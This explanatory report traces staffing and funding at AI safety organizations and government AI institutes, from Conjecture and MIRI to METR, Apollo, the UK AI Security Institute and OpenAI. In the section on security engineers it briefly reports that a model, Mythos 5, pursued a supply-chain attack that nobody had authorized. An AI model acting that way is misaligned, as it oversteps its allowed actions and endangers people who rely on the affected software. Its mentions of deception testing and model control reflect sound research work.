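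The anonymous critics of Redwood published a second critique, of Conjecture, in June 2023. They thought Conjecture had scaled before it had any promising results. As they understood it, Conjecture's leaders believed a larger team would test more ideas and so find better ones. The critics thought the reverse was more likely, because a young research group will probably need to change direction, and a larger one spends more time on management and has more people defending pet projects. They argued that this is worse in alignment research than in an ordinary startup, where customers soon tell the company if the product is bad. They also said Conjecture's leaders lacked experience, though Alfour had run a company with more than 30 staff. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior people until it had found research worth expanding, and perhaps to shrink first.

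Conjecture worked mainly on interpretability and on theories of how language models behave until November 2022, when it turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. Many of the interpretability researchers then left, including Lee Sharkey, one of the most prominent. The two people who wrote Conjecture's best-received theoretical work also left in late 2022.

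Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece. They objected that the critics had attacked strategies Conjecture had already dropped, drawn on confidential discussions with funders and made little attempt to engage with its current work. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material was public information or their own opinion. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, and had said so before the critique appeared. Conjecture's reply did not address the argument about fast hiring.

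One reader, who had never worked at Conjecture, thought outsiders rarely knew enough to tell a company when to stop hiring, and that the critics were judging a strategy of long shots by its early failures. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of twenty were a lot to commit to speculative research, and that, as at Redwood, a much smaller team could have tried several ideas.

### What the collapse of FTX did to hiring

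Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023. The critics believed this was mainly because it could not raise enough money to expand as planned. It had sought a second round of investment from people in the effective altruism movement, who might have paid for research alone. That round largely failed, and Conjecture turned back to venture capitalists. The critics guessed that by mid-2023 about a third of its staff were working on products such as a transcription service.

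In August 2022, Conjecture discussed its plans with about 15 people who recommended grants and with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the FTX exchange. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was also one of Conjecture's investors. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse probably made it harder for Conjecture to raise money, but funders also had doubts about Conjecture itself, so the collapse may not have been decisive.

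The $6.6 million Redwood never received was equal to nearly half of all the money it had raised for its own work. FHI staff had spent the summer of 2022 traveling to and from the Bahamas to meet Bankman-Fried's circle, and FTX's collapse ended hopes of a rich new patron. But the collapse can't explain why FHI's staff shrank, because FHI had been unable to hire freely for two years and already had money it could not spend. MIRI had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back for other reasons before FTX failed.

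A promised grant is a risky basis for hiring because salaries are still due even if the grant doesn't arrive. MIRI tries to protect itself by keeping two years of spending in reserve. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, enough for 15 months at its planned budget, so it held its first fundraiser in six years. It could not then tell applicants whether the communications team would hire one or two people or many more.

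The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI wanted. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. Together the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made it much more confident about hiring. The two donors gave nearly four times as much as the fundraiser's 350 or so contributors and its matching grant combined, so MIRI's plans depend heavily on a few people.

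### Telling the causes apart

When a host institution blocks hiring, posts stay empty even when there is money to fill them, and more fundraising doesn't help. Open Philanthropy's grant could have paid for many more researchers at FHI, but only the faculty could approve their appointments. Meanwhile, people leave one at a time as their contracts end, starting with those on the shortest contracts, who are usually junior staff.

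When an organization changes its research strategy, it tends to cut a whole specialty at once, often while advertising for other kinds of staff. At MIRI in 2024, mathematicians were looking for work while communications specialists were joining. Such changes may not show up at all in total headcount. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its 2020 peak, although it had dropped most of the research it funded in 2020.

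A lack of money usually shows first in job offers that an organization postpones or never makes. It can also change which roles the organization hires for, as at Conjecture, where investors wanted products. Management problems are harder to see from outside. One sign is that people who keep the organization running leave, as Cotton-Barratt and Singh did at FHI, which makes it harder to recruit and look after everyone else. But Singh was also doing the work that the faculty's rules created, so her departure can't be blamed on management alone.

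### When cutting back was the right decision

Soares gave a good reason for stopping MIRI's 2017 research. He believed that advanced AI might arrive before the work produced useful results, and slow progress would then be little better than none. Continuing would have taken time from people who might find something better. MIRI had already hired them, but that was no reason to keep going, and hiring the ten more researchers it had planned to add would have made the eventual change more painful.

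The case for losing the Agent Foundations team is weaker. One reader of the strategy update pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core of the alignment problem, too few to conclude that it was hopeless. Another asked why MIRI would campaign for a pause in AI development but not support the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind.

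Separation may still have been better for the team than staying. Someone who had drafted an open letter against the decision changed their mind after talking to the researchers. In their own organization, the researchers could raise money and set their agenda without depending on leaders who no longer believed in the work. But they lost months to the handover and left without secure funding.

The AI governance team's departure from FHI went better. The team left as a group in 2021, while it was still growing, and could then hire without the faculty's permission. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on the whole institute in 2019 or 2020, when it had about 40 staff and much of its largest grant unspent. The staff might have taken some of that money to a new organization if Open Philanthropy and the university had agreed. Instead, most of them left separately over the next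 four years.

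## METR, Apollo Research and a new team at Arcadia Impact: growing slowly or starting new groups

Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months. METR, also in Berkeley, has taken about two years to grow from 20 people to 35, although it had the money to hire more. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people using them, opened in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It has since added a product team and an office in San Francisco. A newer team at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, had eight people after four months.

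### METR

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and began testing whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. The project started inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, with what METR called a small team of employees and contractors. It left ARC and took the name METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

METR's job ads for a *Head of Operations* and a *Head of People*, probably from the summer of 2024, give its size as about 20, and its ad for an *Operations Lead* gives it as about 25. By August 2026 METR had 35 people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider. METR now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff besides its leaders and policy staff, so the total may be closer to 40.

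Growing from 20 people to 35 in two years is about 32% a year. At that rate, if nobody leaves, roughly a quarter of the staff are newcomers, compared with three-quarters under Redwood's plan.

METR wanted to grow faster than this and had the money to do so. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced about $17 million from a group of large donors, and in the six months to August 2026 METR raised commitments of about $71 million, or about $2 million for each of its 35 people. Barnes told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger, but that a shortage of suitable people was holding it back. In one ad, METR (2026) offered researchers up to $503,116 a year and said it might pay exceptional ones much more.

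METR has shortened its trials for job candidates. Its early call for applicants described one to three work tests, one or two interviews and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. The trial now typically takes about two days, according to METR's *Careers*, and follows some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks and interviews. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial. Someone with a job can fit in a two-day trial much more easily than the months-long ones Redwood's critics described, but METR learns less in two days about how a person copes when a project goes badly.

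METR also gets to know some people over a longer period before hiring them permanently. Many of its early research assistants became full-time researchers, and METR wrote that both sides found the experience useful for judging fit. In spring 2026, it gave permanent jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Researchers at METR work in "streams", each with its own subject. In March 2026 METR was hiring mainly for the stream that runs its tests on new models, and it wanted skill in engineering and carrying out projects more than in research science. In another ad, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asked for people who could set a team's research agenda and had hired and developed researchers before. It was therefore looking outside for some of the people who would supervise its newcomers.

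Such people usually have jobs already, so METR's growth could draw staff away from other safety groups. Someone who helps with METR's hiring wrote in an online discussion that only two or three of its employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic answered that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, since many people spend years around the field without a full-time job in it. But METR's technical staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two people who kept Redwood going, and Ajeya Cotra, who was at Open Philanthropy when it funded Redwood.

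### Apollo Research

When Apollo opened in May 2023, it estimated that it was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year, and thought it could make good use of $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy supported it with a grant (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Apollo also had a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lets a new group operate under its legal status, so it could start work before building its own full administration.

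A year later, Apollo Research (2024) described teams for testing models and for interpretability, and a small governance team. According to its *18-month update* (2024), by December 2024 it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and planned more tests the following year.

Apollo's job openings have changed a good deal since then. At the end of 2025, it was hiring for every team, and the openings included its first post in Washington and its first legal and compliance manager. It also wanted engineers to run a new round of tests every couple of weeks on models from the major labs, and others to build the internal software that had let its research grow. Several applicants said in interviews that they had applied because Apollo described its culture so clearly. Describing the culture in writing gives newcomers some shared context before they arrive, but only what an organization is happy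 to publish.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can also take investment and make a profit. It set up a separate team to build products, starting with a tool that monitors AI agents. It later advertised for an engineering manager, a security engineer and engineers to work with customers. Apollo said it was also increasing its spending on research, testing and governance, unlike Conjecture, which turned to products after a funding round failed. Whether the researchers stay independent will depend partly on how much of Apollo's income comes from the product.

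Apollo's San Francisco office had three people in May 2026, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) set a goal of at least ten by the end of the year. Existing staff can transfer there. If several do, the new office will have people who know how Apollo works, but London will lose some of its experienced staff.

### Eight people in four months at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact already ran LASR Labs, a training program for AI safety researchers, and had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. It applied to the institute for money to hire researchers who would work with the institute's alignment team. Andrew Draganov, who was taking part in LASR Labs, came in to help with the application. His job kept expanding, and he became the new team's research lead. In June 2026 he and Erin Robertson, Arcadia's co-director, wrote an account of the team's first four months.

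The team hired seven researchers to start together, which is very unusual for a new group. Draganov paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Applicants had to explain a gap in AI safety research, how they would tackle it and how they would get the results to people who could use them. Draganov's team graded the proposals without seeing the applicants' names.

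He found the proposals and the references most useful. He thinks the team would have judged research ability about as well with only those two, and that the interviews mainly helped it see who would fit in. The process cost about $10,000, plus the time spent on grading, which is little compared with the cost of a bad hire. But he judged the process by how he felt about people who had just started, and he couldn't know how the rejected applicants would have done.

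Draganov thinks a written proposal resembles research work now that AI tools do so much of the programming. When readers asked to see the test, he offered to share it privately with people who were hiring. If another group used a published version, applicants could have had months to prepare. That is a good reason to keep the test private, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a safety team considers good work.

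Draganov was less happy with his networking. He spent a lot of time on contacts of varying use, and often couldn't tell in advance which conversations would be worth having. Funders' suggestions helped because funders talk to so many senior people, although he saw those suggestions as a biased summary. He also advised grant applicants to get at least a written reference from someone senior. One reader suggested the easier alternative of listing the people consulted about the project and what each thought.

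Robertson wrote about the team's culture but was careful not to claim that it was good yet. She had planned it before anyone joined, borrowing from how LASR Labs ran its groups of trainees. Planning ahead makes sense for a team that begins with seven newcomers, because they have no colleagues with established habits to learn from. Robertson was about to leave for a full-time job at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so others would have to carry out much of the plan.

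### The first managers and operations staff

In a team of around ten people, a research lead can still do most of the managing, but it takes up a lot of research time. Draganov was also the Arcadia team's program manager. When the team had eight people, it was already advertising for a senior generalist to take over as program manager and help build the team, and for someone to handle communications and operations. The team could leave some administration to the rest of Arcadia, as Apollo could leave some to its sponsor.

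METR had begun to divide up this work by the time it had about 20 people. The new head of operations would report to the existing chief operating officer and manage one or two people and some contractors. The head of people would report to the chief executive and take charge of recruitment, onboarding, culture and support for managers. METR also looked for a recruiter and was willing to make the job part-time (*Technical Recruiter*).

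When METR had about 25 people, it advertised for an operations lead to set up monthly accounts and a quarterly budget, run payroll, deal with lawyers and prepare board meetings. METR warned applicants that it had not yet worked out many of its processes. By August 2025 about five people worked in operations, and METR advertised for a *Director of Operations* to oversee them. It said it had a "significant gap" in experience of managing teams. The director would help managers lead their staff, deal with poor performance and coach people who were struggling.

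METR advertised at least three times for someone to run much of its operations, and it hired an experienced COO in 2026. The earlier hires may have left or the job may have changed, but METR seems to have had trouble deciding who should do this work. If someone had taken over coaching managers when METR had 20 people, it might not have had such a gap at 30.

An organization approaching 50 people needs managers who can run whole functions without the founder. 80,000 Hours describes several such jobs in a career review on fast-growing AI safety organizations. A COO helps set strategy and builds the systems to carry it out, often with a director of operations running the daily work. A chief of staff takes over part of the chief executive's job, such as a hiring round or public statements. A recruiting lead keeps looking for candidates even when there is no vacancy. Research managers plan projects,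 set goals and review papers, which leaves research leads more time to choose what to study.

One nonprofit in the review planned to grow from about 40 people to 80 in a year. Its managers would have to hire and train 40 people while probably learning their own jobs.

Two surveys of AI safety organizations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that senior managers and operations leaders were the hardest to hire. Organizations want both management experience and detailed knowledge of AI safety, and few applicants have both, so many organizations promote junior employees. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in someone who could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy. Someone promoted from within already shares the organization's context but has to learn to manage on the job, and their staff suffer while they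 learn, as happened with some of Redwood's managers.

### More organizations or larger ones

In 2023, soon after co-founding Apollo, Marius Hobbhahn argued that AI safety needed many more organizations. Apollo's first hiring round was still open, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that there were 2 suitable people for every place in the field if they had to contribute within a month, and 20 if they could have up to six months and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method, and that as a founder he was biased.

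Hobbhahn pointed out that most industries expect new staff to contribute little for the first couple of months. AI safety groups could insist on people who were useful from the first day. That was convenient for each group but bad for the field, because it left no openings for people who needed some training.

He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He thought existing groups might achieve tenfold growth in four years, but that doing it in two would probably require new groups. He suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. If a group failed, its members could join another one, and many of them would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

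Hobbhahn also answered the objection that each new group needs a research lead, and people with that experience mostly work at the big labs. He replied that people learn to lead by trying, and that a young group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work while it looked for a direction. He gave a similar answer about the shortage of mentors. He answered concerns about administration by saying that plenty of operations people wanted to join the field and that sponsors could do much of the work.

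His answer on research leads is only partly convincing. Tenfold growth in two years means doubling about every seven months, close to the rate Redwood had planned. Dividing the newcomers among more organizations doesn't reduce the number of newcomers per experienced person. It does give more people a chance to lead, and some will be good at it, but their first recruits will work under someone still learning.

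The field has grown much more slowly than he wanted. McAleese's estimates imply growth of about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, while even tenfold growth in four years would require 78% a year. Many of the positions are in small groups, though, since McAleese's 67 technical organizations averaged nine people each.

Hobbhahn was right that there were plenty of applicants. In more recent interviews with job seekers and hiring staff, one organization reported 670 applications for one post, and a hiring manager usually found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Excessive caution explains some of the delay, but one organization found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials.

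METR can be short of talent while Hobbhahn sees a surplus, because many people could do useful work under a good supervisor but few can supervise them or work well without supervision. METR's ads and the two surveys show that Hobbhahn was too optimistic about operations, at least at senior level.

Apollo's record supports founding new groups, because within 18 months it was testing an OpenAI model before release. But it is one success, led by the person making the argument, and small groups that close quietly are easy to overlook. On the whole, later events support starting more small groups if each has a capable research lead and can use another organization's administration. Arcadia's team had both, as well as a government team to work with. Hobbhahn's approach also limits the damage if a group fails. At his highest figure, five people cost $1.5 million for a year, about 15% of what Conjecture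 raised.

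## Government institutes: growth in Britain and cuts in the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute, which works with Arcadia Impact's new team, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce in a government department where one researcher worked on the most advanced AI. Three years later it had about 200 staff.

The United States opened a similar institute in 2024 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Around the same time, the Trump administration was dismissing recent hires across the federal government, including at NIST.

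### From one researcher to about 200 staff

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher, and he had paused his PhD to take the job, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Money was less of a problem, because the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2023).

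At first Hogarth reported the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI instead of its headcount. Rajkumar had three years. Eleven weeks later the team's total was more than 50 years, and *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. This measure favors senior people, and it may have made the taskforce look stronger than it was, because some of them were borrowed from universities. Its first research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge went back to academic work after six months.

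In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

| Date | Size | Group |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the department |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
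| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff |

The May 2024 figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the last two come from its job advert, *Director AISI*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had only about 100 employees a month before that advert, probably because it counted just the technical staff.

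Growing from 30 technical people to 100 in about two years is close to 80% a year. At that rate, if nobody leaves, 44% of them have been there less than a year and median tenure is 14 months. The true pace is uncertain because "technical staff" may include more kinds of job than "technical researchers". The institute may also have passed 100 well before June 2026, which would mean it grew faster at first and has slowed since.

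The AI Security Institute now receives £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. That is £330,000 per staff member, more than twice its top technical salary, so a good part of the budget must go on things other than pay.

### Hiring and pay inside the civil service

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, can allow exceptions, and in 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help. The people the institute wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

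*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes an arrangement called a class approval, in which the Commission approves a type of job and a way of choosing people for it. The institute can then fill several such jobs without asking about each person, as long as it holds technical and behavioral interviews and reports whom it has appointed. The Commission allowed only a few of these appointments at first, then raised the number once it was satisfied with the reports. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

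The institute was already hiring without competition that summer. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, DSIT reported 16 appointments by exception in July and August, and said that many of its recent appointments of this kind were technical staff for the institute.

Pay was harder to fix. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and admitted that "We can't compete on compensation." By 2026 the institute was offering most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the salary is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, and the employer's pension contribution applies only to the salary. A senior engineer can earn more than the institute's director, whose pay starts at £100,000.

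METR's highest advertised salary is more than two and a half times £145,000 (about $195,000). The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to return to industry.

Vetting also limits who the institute can hire. Both technical jobs it advertised in July and August 2026 needed a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in Britain. The institute sponsors people through the process, but most frontier labs are in California, and many people with the right experience have never lived in Britain. Applicants for one of these jobs also faced a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews before vetting began, a much longer process than the one week the institute had described to the Commission.

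### Two-year posts

Ministers can bring in specialists without competition, but only for up to two years, a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed in 2025 with the pay or rank of a civil service director, all to 24-month posts. They included the heads of testing and alignment, whose terms should end around spring 2027.

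If every technical recruit starts on a two-year post and the team grows by 80% a year, about a quarter of the team reaches the end of a term each year. In a team of 100, that means about 25 decisions a year about who stays, and a newcomer has to replace each person who leaves. The Future of Humanity Institute lost its staff as similar contracts expired after Oxford stopped it from hiring. The AI Security Institute can still hire, so for now it mostly loses time and some experienced people to the short terms.

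It is unclear how many staff the institute loses to AI companies, though most of the senior people known to have left went elsewhere. Krueger returned to academia. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms from AI, as a research director in October 2023, but she had gone back to other projects by February. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy with the institute's executives for two years, left in October 2026 to run a nonprofit, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026). But engineers' moves to frontier labs are rarely announced, so these cases are weak evidence about the wider staff.

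### Program managers and security engineers

About half of the AI Security Institute's staff are technical, and the rest work in policy, operations, delivery and national security. When it advertised for a director, the institute planned to have two equal leaders, with a chief research officer running the science and the director running policy, national security and operations. A separate strategy unit explains the technical work to ministers and checks whether the institute is having any effect, a job that the institute's *Strategy Lead* advert calls "friendly scrutiny".

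In October 2023 the taskforce advertised for senior research engineers and software engineers. Four months later the institute was looking for a head of engineering and leaders for its work on cyberattacks and on model safeguards. The 15 senior appointments of 2025 included seven engineers or engineering managers, a chief information security officer and a technical program manager.

The AI Security Institute was hiring another program manager in August 2026 for the team that tests models' hacking skills and their ability to work on their own. According to the advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), the manager takes a vague question, agrees with researchers on what would count as an answer, sets milestones and works out which tasks have to wait for others. The manager can also recommend that a project stop. The institute wanted someone to do this full time,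 but "without imposing process that gets in the team's way".

Security work has changed in a similar way. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026), the AI Security Institute asked for a good software engineer who could learn security on the job. The engineer would build safe settings into shared systems so that researchers wouldn't have to secure each experiment themselves. An incident at the institute shows the need for this work. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) that nobody had authorized, according to an analysis the institute published in October 2026.

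### A new name and three directors

On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reports that the government removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from the institute's concerns, and that the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. By July the institute was recruiting for a new team on criminal uses of AI.

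The change was smaller than the name suggests. The institute still studies how AI systems influence people, and it appointed a lead engineer for societal impacts that October. It also continued its research on alignment and on controlling models that may not behave as intended. Chowdhury, its best-known specialist in social harms, had left a year before the change.

The institute has had three directors in three years. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's office, led it from 2023. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in autumn 2025 that Adam Beaumont had replaced him. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026. Henry de Zoete then became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

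At the end of September 2026, Jade Leung stepped back as the institute's technology chief for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and played a leading part in building the institute's research. Since August 2025, she had split her time between the institute and the prime minister's office.

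Despite the turnover, the new leaders already had ties to the institute. De Zoete was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and helped set up the institute in that role, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and later ran the institute's research teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Hogarth was still chair, and Ilott, who had moved up to a senior post in the department, helped recruit the new director.

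So strategy and government connections had more continuity than technical leadership. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind in 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. Neither he nor Gal is on the institute's current list of leaders, which also has no chief research officer, although the institute had planned to have one. The list does include Chris Summerfield, a research director since early 2024, and Pawan Mudigonda, who also came from Google DeepMind. A researcher who joined in 2024 to work under Irving and Leung may now be working for people with different scientific interests.

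Civil service rules do little to prevent this kind of turnover. The institute expects its director to stay for at least three years, but the contract doesn't require it.

### What the larger institute has produced

The institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024). Thirteen months later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported a total of more than 30. The number of models tested per year therefore seems to have stayed about the same or risen slightly, while the technical team grew a good deal.

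Each person may have been doing just as much work as before, since newer models can work on their own for much longer and testing them takes more effort. The staff also built tests for early signs of self-replication, found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and ran a study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Other governments and companies use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models.

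The institute can also work fast. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The institute's critics worry more about its powers than its productivity. It cannot regulate companies, and The New York Times reported that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are made. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts may be true if companies explain their methods in outline but withhold the details. The institute also shares much of its research only with companies and parts of government, so its work is hard for outsiders to judge.

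Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but warn against overstretching its technical staff. They advise it not to become a research funder, though it already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams. Yet they also want the institute to help British testing companies grow, set requirements for government buyers and start a large research program, perhaps on ways to verify what AI agents do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that staff would have time for this extra work only if they did less testing of new models.

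### The American institute

The American institute was meant to rely partly on outside organizations. NIST (2024) described a team from frontier labs, universities and government, with offices in San Francisco and Washington and a supporting consortium of more than 280 organizations. By the end of 2024, the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Kelly left the next month, and the dismissals of probationary staff followed. In June the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" as Britain had done.

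The center survived, and that autumn the British and American governments agreed to have their institutes work more closely together and exchange staff. But the center remained small. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, when Britain was spending roughly $88 million a year on its institute. If each employee cost $250,000, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

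Meanwhile, the administration had become more interested in testing. In May 2026 it was considering rules, somewhat similar to Britain's approach, for vetting AI models, and by September US agencies were reviewing new models before release. If the center expanded quickly to help with this, it would again face the onboarding load of 2024, with fewer staff who had been through it before.

### Why probation rules hit young organizations hardest

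Most new US government employees serve a probationary period of one year, or two years for many specialist appointments. During that time an agency can dismiss them with little notice and they have few rights of appeal, so they are the easiest people to remove when an administration wants to cut the workforce quickly.

For an old agency this is painful but bearable, because most of its staff finished probation long ago. The newcomer share is much higher in a fast-growing group. The table shows how many of its people would be on probation, assuming that nobody leaves the growing groups:

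| Organization | One-year probation | Two-year probation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable size, replaces 5% of staff a year | 5% | 10% |
| Grows 25% a year | 20% | 36% |
| Doubles every year | 50% | 75% |
| Less than a year old | 100% | 100% |

NIST as a whole was probably near the top of this table and its AI institute near the bottom. The institute was about a year old when the dismissals began, so almost everyone it had recruited from outside government was in their first year or just past it. Staff who had transferred from elsewhere in NIST may have been safer, although some long-serving officials also counted as probationary because they had recently changed jobs.

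Cuts of this kind are made regardless of what people do. A new institute hires specialists because the government lacks them, and those specialists are the first to be dismissed. The cuts also make later recruiting harder, since a candidate from an AI company has to accept both a lower salary and the risk of dismissal within months. Redwood had similar trouble recruiting when its leaders were considering closing it.

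Britain's two-year posts carry the same risk, though staff would leave more slowly. A government that lost interest in the institute could let terms run out without dismissing anyone. By the estimate above, the institute would lose up to a quarter of its technical staff in a year, and the remaining staff would have some time to take over the work.

### Political backing, pay and legal status

Both institutes faced a change of government early on. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the British one in November 2023, and Labour won power eight months later. The new government kept it, and de Zoete, once Sunak's adviser, became its director under Labour. It has now operated under three prime ministers from two parties. The American institute lost its political sponsors after about a year to an administration that had campaigned against much of their AI policy.

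Britain's advantage was that it could hire quickly and then keep hiring for three years. Pay explains less of the difference between the two countries, because the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, close to the British institute's top technical salary. Both are far below what frontier labs offer.

The British institute grew without the protection of a statute. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to give it a statutory basis, but two years later it still had no legal power to make companies share their models. NIST has existed by act of Congress since 1901, but that did not protect its probationary staff. A statute can make an institute harder to abolish, but its budget and staffing still depend on whoever is in office.

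That leaves political backing as the best explanation for why one grew and the other was cut, though two cases aren't enough to prove it. The two are also hard to compare directly, because the British institute does its own research and funds other people's, while the American center can draw on NIST's laboratories, its consortium and other agencies. The American budget therefore understates the center's resources. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and in September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain's much larger team went without access to those models for 17 days.

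## OpenAI: safety teams formed, dissolved and rebuilt

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had plenty of money and no civil service rules to slow its hiring. Since 2023 it has had at least four teams working on the most serious risks of its own models. By the autumn of 2026 it had dissolved three of them, and the Financial Times had reported the end of the fourth, a report OpenAI denies. Many of their members moved to other work inside the company, so its total safety staff may well have grown throughout.

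### From 375 employees to several thousand

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and about 770 that November, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless he came back.

Doubling in nine months is growth of about 160% a year. If nobody left, 62% of staff had joined within the past year and the median tenure was just under nine months, so most of the people who signed had probably been at OpenAI for less than a year.

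The company now has several thousand employees and is still hiring. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of job adverts, listed 749 open posts in August 2026, almost as many as OpenAI had employees in late 2023. Pay helps it recruit at this rate. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average that year and spent about £2.3 million on each, mostly in salaries and share awards. This average is 16 times the top technical package at Britain's AI Security Institute.

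David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote that this made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as reported by TechCrunch and quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI's growth supports his claim. If the company has 5,000 staff, the 375 people who worked there in February 2023 would make up at most 7.5% of them.

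### The people who left to found Anthropic

OpenAI lost much of its early safety staff in late 2020 and early 2021. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability research, was another co-founder. Paul Christiano, who had led work on training language models from human feedback, left separately and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

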